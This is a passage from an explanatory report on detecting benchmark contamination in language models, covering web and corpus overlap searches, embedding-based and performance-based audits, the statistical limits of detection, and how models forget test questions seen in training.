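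Overlap is also informative when someone suspects that the questions were adapted from a particular dataset. Suppose a company pays a contractor to write 1,000 health questions and thinks there is a 30% chance that the contractor reworded entries from MASH-QA. A careful search of all 34,000 entries might find nothing 5% of the time if the contractor reworded entries, and 95% of the time if the contractor didn't. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and lowers the probability of rewording from 30% to about 2%.

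Even the averaged similarity is of some use here. If the contractor had reworded a random sample of MASH-QA, the benchmark would be about as similar to MASH-QA as MASH-QA is to itself. A clearly lower score would make wholesale copying unlikely, provided the rewording hadn't changed the style too much, but it wouldn't rule out 50 adapted questions among the 1,000.

### Searching the web

Wang and colleagues adapted AICrypto's 135 multiple-choice questions from university exams and public practice sites, and had experts rewrite them all by changing numbers, wording and the order of the options. To check for contamination, they searched DuckDuckGo for each question and measured how many of its word sequences also occurred in the closest of the top ten results.

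| Measure | 5-word sequences | 7-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Median overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Mean overlap | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Questions with overlap above 0.3 | 12 of 135 | 6 of 135 |
| Questions with overlap above 0.5 | 4 of 135 | 3 of 135 |

At least half the questions share no sequence of five words with the closest page. This is good evidence that the rewriting removed the original wording, but only weak evidence that the models hadn't learned to answer the questions. For example, one question asks for the decryption of 44 using a cipher built from the primes 11 and 17. If the original exam used different primes, its version would still be a semantic duplicate, but the search would probably miss it. OpenAI's o3 got 132 of the 135 questions right, and we can't tell from the overlap figures whether it had learned the originals or just knows basic cryptography.

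For the code-breaking challenges, Wang and colleagues compared success rates instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the 85 challenges with official solutions online and 68% of the 65 without. All 17 models did worse on the challenges with published solutions, so Wang and colleagues infer that contamination hasn't meaningfully inflated the results.

This is more direct than measuring overlap, because it uses the scores that contamination is supposed to raise. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which could hide a benefit from having seen the solutions. Wang and colleagues also have competition results for human experts on 100 of the challenges. If the experts did equally well on both groups of challenges, the inference would be much stronger.

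### Searching open corpora

*Infini-gram mini* searched 46 terabytes of text from collections like those that developers train on, whereas a search engine returns a few pages from today's web. Its index takes up 44% as much space as the text and can count the occurrences of any string within seconds.

In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty, compared with none from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. For 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline, the correct answer appeared in the same form as in the benchmark. The overlap arose because some benchmarks had taken their questions from the web, online quizzes had reused questions from other benchmarks, and blogs and papers had quoted individual questions as examples.

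The search's main weakness is that it finds only exact string matches. It labelled 0.4% of MBPP's programming problems dirty in DCLM-baseline, while Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's data. The two corpora differ, but the gap is so large that the search method probably explains much of it.

Exact search would be especially unreliable for the medical benchmark. It looks for 50-character strings, so it can't match a shorter question such as "What dose of spermidine did they use?" If a user had posted a question on Reddit with its original misspellings, a search for GPT-4's corrected version could miss it.

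A match shows that the question was available to developers, though they may have filtered it out before training. If a search finds no match, it rules out only the exact wording in the collections searched, and a closed model's developer may have used many others.

### Testing the model

Another approach is to look for traces of training in the model. Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, do this with embeddings taken from the tested model. They embed all the benchmark questions, train the model on them for one pass, and embed them again. Questions that are new to the model should move more than questions it already knows. If question i has the embedding **z**ᵢ before this training and **z′**ᵢ after it, the kernel divergence is

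(1/E) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−‖**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ‖²) × | ‖**z′**ᵢ − **z′**ⱼ‖² − ‖**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ‖² |

The last part is how much the squared distance between two questions changes. The exponential gives more weight to pairs that started close together, and E adjusts for the total weight. A pair whose squared distance goes from 0.4 to 0.5 contributes exp(−0.4) × 0.1 = 0.067 before the division by E, while a pair that goes from 1.6 to 1.7 contributes only 0.020. The contamination score is the negative of the divergence, so it is higher when the questions move less.

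Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in known proportions and checked whether the score rose with the share of seen texts. On three public test sets, the average rank correlation was 0.990. Unseen texts in such sets are often newer than seen ones, so a method can succeed just by detecting which texts are newer. When both kinds came from the same sources, the correlation was still 0.944.

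Leaving out the training step and using the average similarity between the texts as the score lowered the correlation on one test set from 0.999 to 0.683. Most of the information therefore comes from how the embeddings change during training, which an ordinary similarity comparison can't measure.

The main weakness is that the score only ranks benchmarks for a given model, so no particular value shows that a benchmark is uncontaminated. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't use it on GPT-4o.

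*ConStat* (2024) compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on reference benchmarks. Suppose other models that score 60% on a set of newly written questions usually score about 62% on the original benchmark. If a model scores 60% on the new questions but 75% on the original, its original score is about 13 points higher than expected. *ConStat* reported very high levels of contamination in two open models, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B.

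The result depends on having a good reference benchmark. Paraphrases of the original questions can be a poor choice, because a model that has learned the originals will often do better on the paraphrases too. *CleanScore* (2026) found that audits comparing original questions with paraphrases miss between about half and all of a leak's effect.

Comparing a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions can still detect large leaks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured this gap in deliberately contaminated models, using a clean version of each model as a baseline. The average gap was 0.187 after training on the test set and −0.012 after training only on the legitimate training questions. The audit flagged 62% to 86% of the models in the contaminated groups and neither of the two models in the clean control group.

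### How reliable are the tests?

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detection methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). In one part of the study, they used 2,000 texts per dataset, roughly the size of a benchmark, to test whether a model had trained on them. Half the datasets were training data and half were test data from the same sources.

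| Method | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the texts with others known to be unseen | 28 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether other examples from the dataset help the model predict a text | 16 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Compares the texts with artificial ones | 12 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every dataset, so it was right half the time. The best method needs unseen texts that closely resemble the benchmark, and other differences between the two sets can look like signs of training.

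Hosseini and colleagues could create such a set because they keep collecting questions from the same chatbot. They would have to keep some questions private, preferably chosen at random, since questions from a later year might mention new drugs or outbreaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that every new benchmark come with a matched twin so that later audits can compare the two. The twin would stop being useful once developers had trained on it too.

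A more recent method, from *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output. The model predicts the next token of a text, with and without similar texts from the same dataset placed in front. These added texts tend to help if the text is new to the model and to interfere if the model has memorised it. In a patent the model had seen, they corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, while in an unseen patent they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

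In tests on 11 models whose training data is public, Lau and colleagues' method correctly flagged 89% of the datasets the models had been trained on and wrongly flagged 5% of those they hadn't. It tests 16 positions in each of 100 texts, which takes 3,200 requests, few enough to be affordable for commercial models. But all the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so the method may partly be detecting the age of the texts. It also builds on the same idea as CoDeC, which couldn't distinguish training texts from test texts from the same source. It may therefore detect that a model was trained on similar text, rather than on the particular questions. The researchers call their results for commercial models mainly exploratory.

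A negative result from any of these methods can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for telling the two apart. Let e be the difference between the average test result for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. With m questions, an audit with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting contamination if the share of seen questions is at least

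2.486 / (e√m)

For the 1,077 medical questions, this gives:

| Value of e | Smallest share of seen questions the audit can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.05 | None, even if the model has seen them all |

If seen and unseen questions produce the same results, e is 0, the test of the model has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no audit of this kind can work. The formula also assumes the auditor already knows the average for unseen questions. If the auditor must estimate it from another 1,077 questions, the 38% becomes 54%. Shihab and colleagues found the formula inaccurate at the small sample sizes it often recommends, so these figures are only a guide.

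Very small values of e do occur. In Sela (2026), *No Memorization, No Detection*, a method that looks for unusually repetitive output mostly performed at chance on small models that Sela had trained on the test questions. It worked only when the models had memorised the questions word for word. *DVD* (2026) reports that common detection methods also fail when the training data contains reworded test questions.

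### Exposure doesn't always raise the score

Even if a model has trained on a benchmark, its score may not be inflated. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times. They compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

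The effect depended on the amount of other training data. A common rule of thumb, named after the model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a 774-million-parameter model trained on that amount, four copies of each question raised accuracy from 49% to 65%. But many developers use far more text than the rule suggests. For a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no clear effect at 15 times.

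Bordt and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When they put all the copies early in training, the small model lost its advantage after training on five times the Chinchilla amount of other text, even on questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using varied new text.

A similar pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Training on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

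These results cover exact copies, pretraining and models with up to 7 billion parameters. Later work is less reassuring. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that larger models are more sensitive to contamination and that approximate copies can raise scores almost as much as exact ones. OpenAI found that leading models could still reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so models trained on huge amounts of text don't forget everything.

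The effect of contamination also depends on when the model sees the test questions. Olmo 3 saw the copied ZebraLogic puzzles during reinforcement learning, after pretraining, when it had much less new text left to train on. If a model saw the medical questions once at the start of pretraining, the effect on its answers might disappear, but it could be large if the developer fine-tuned the model on the GitHub release just before launch.
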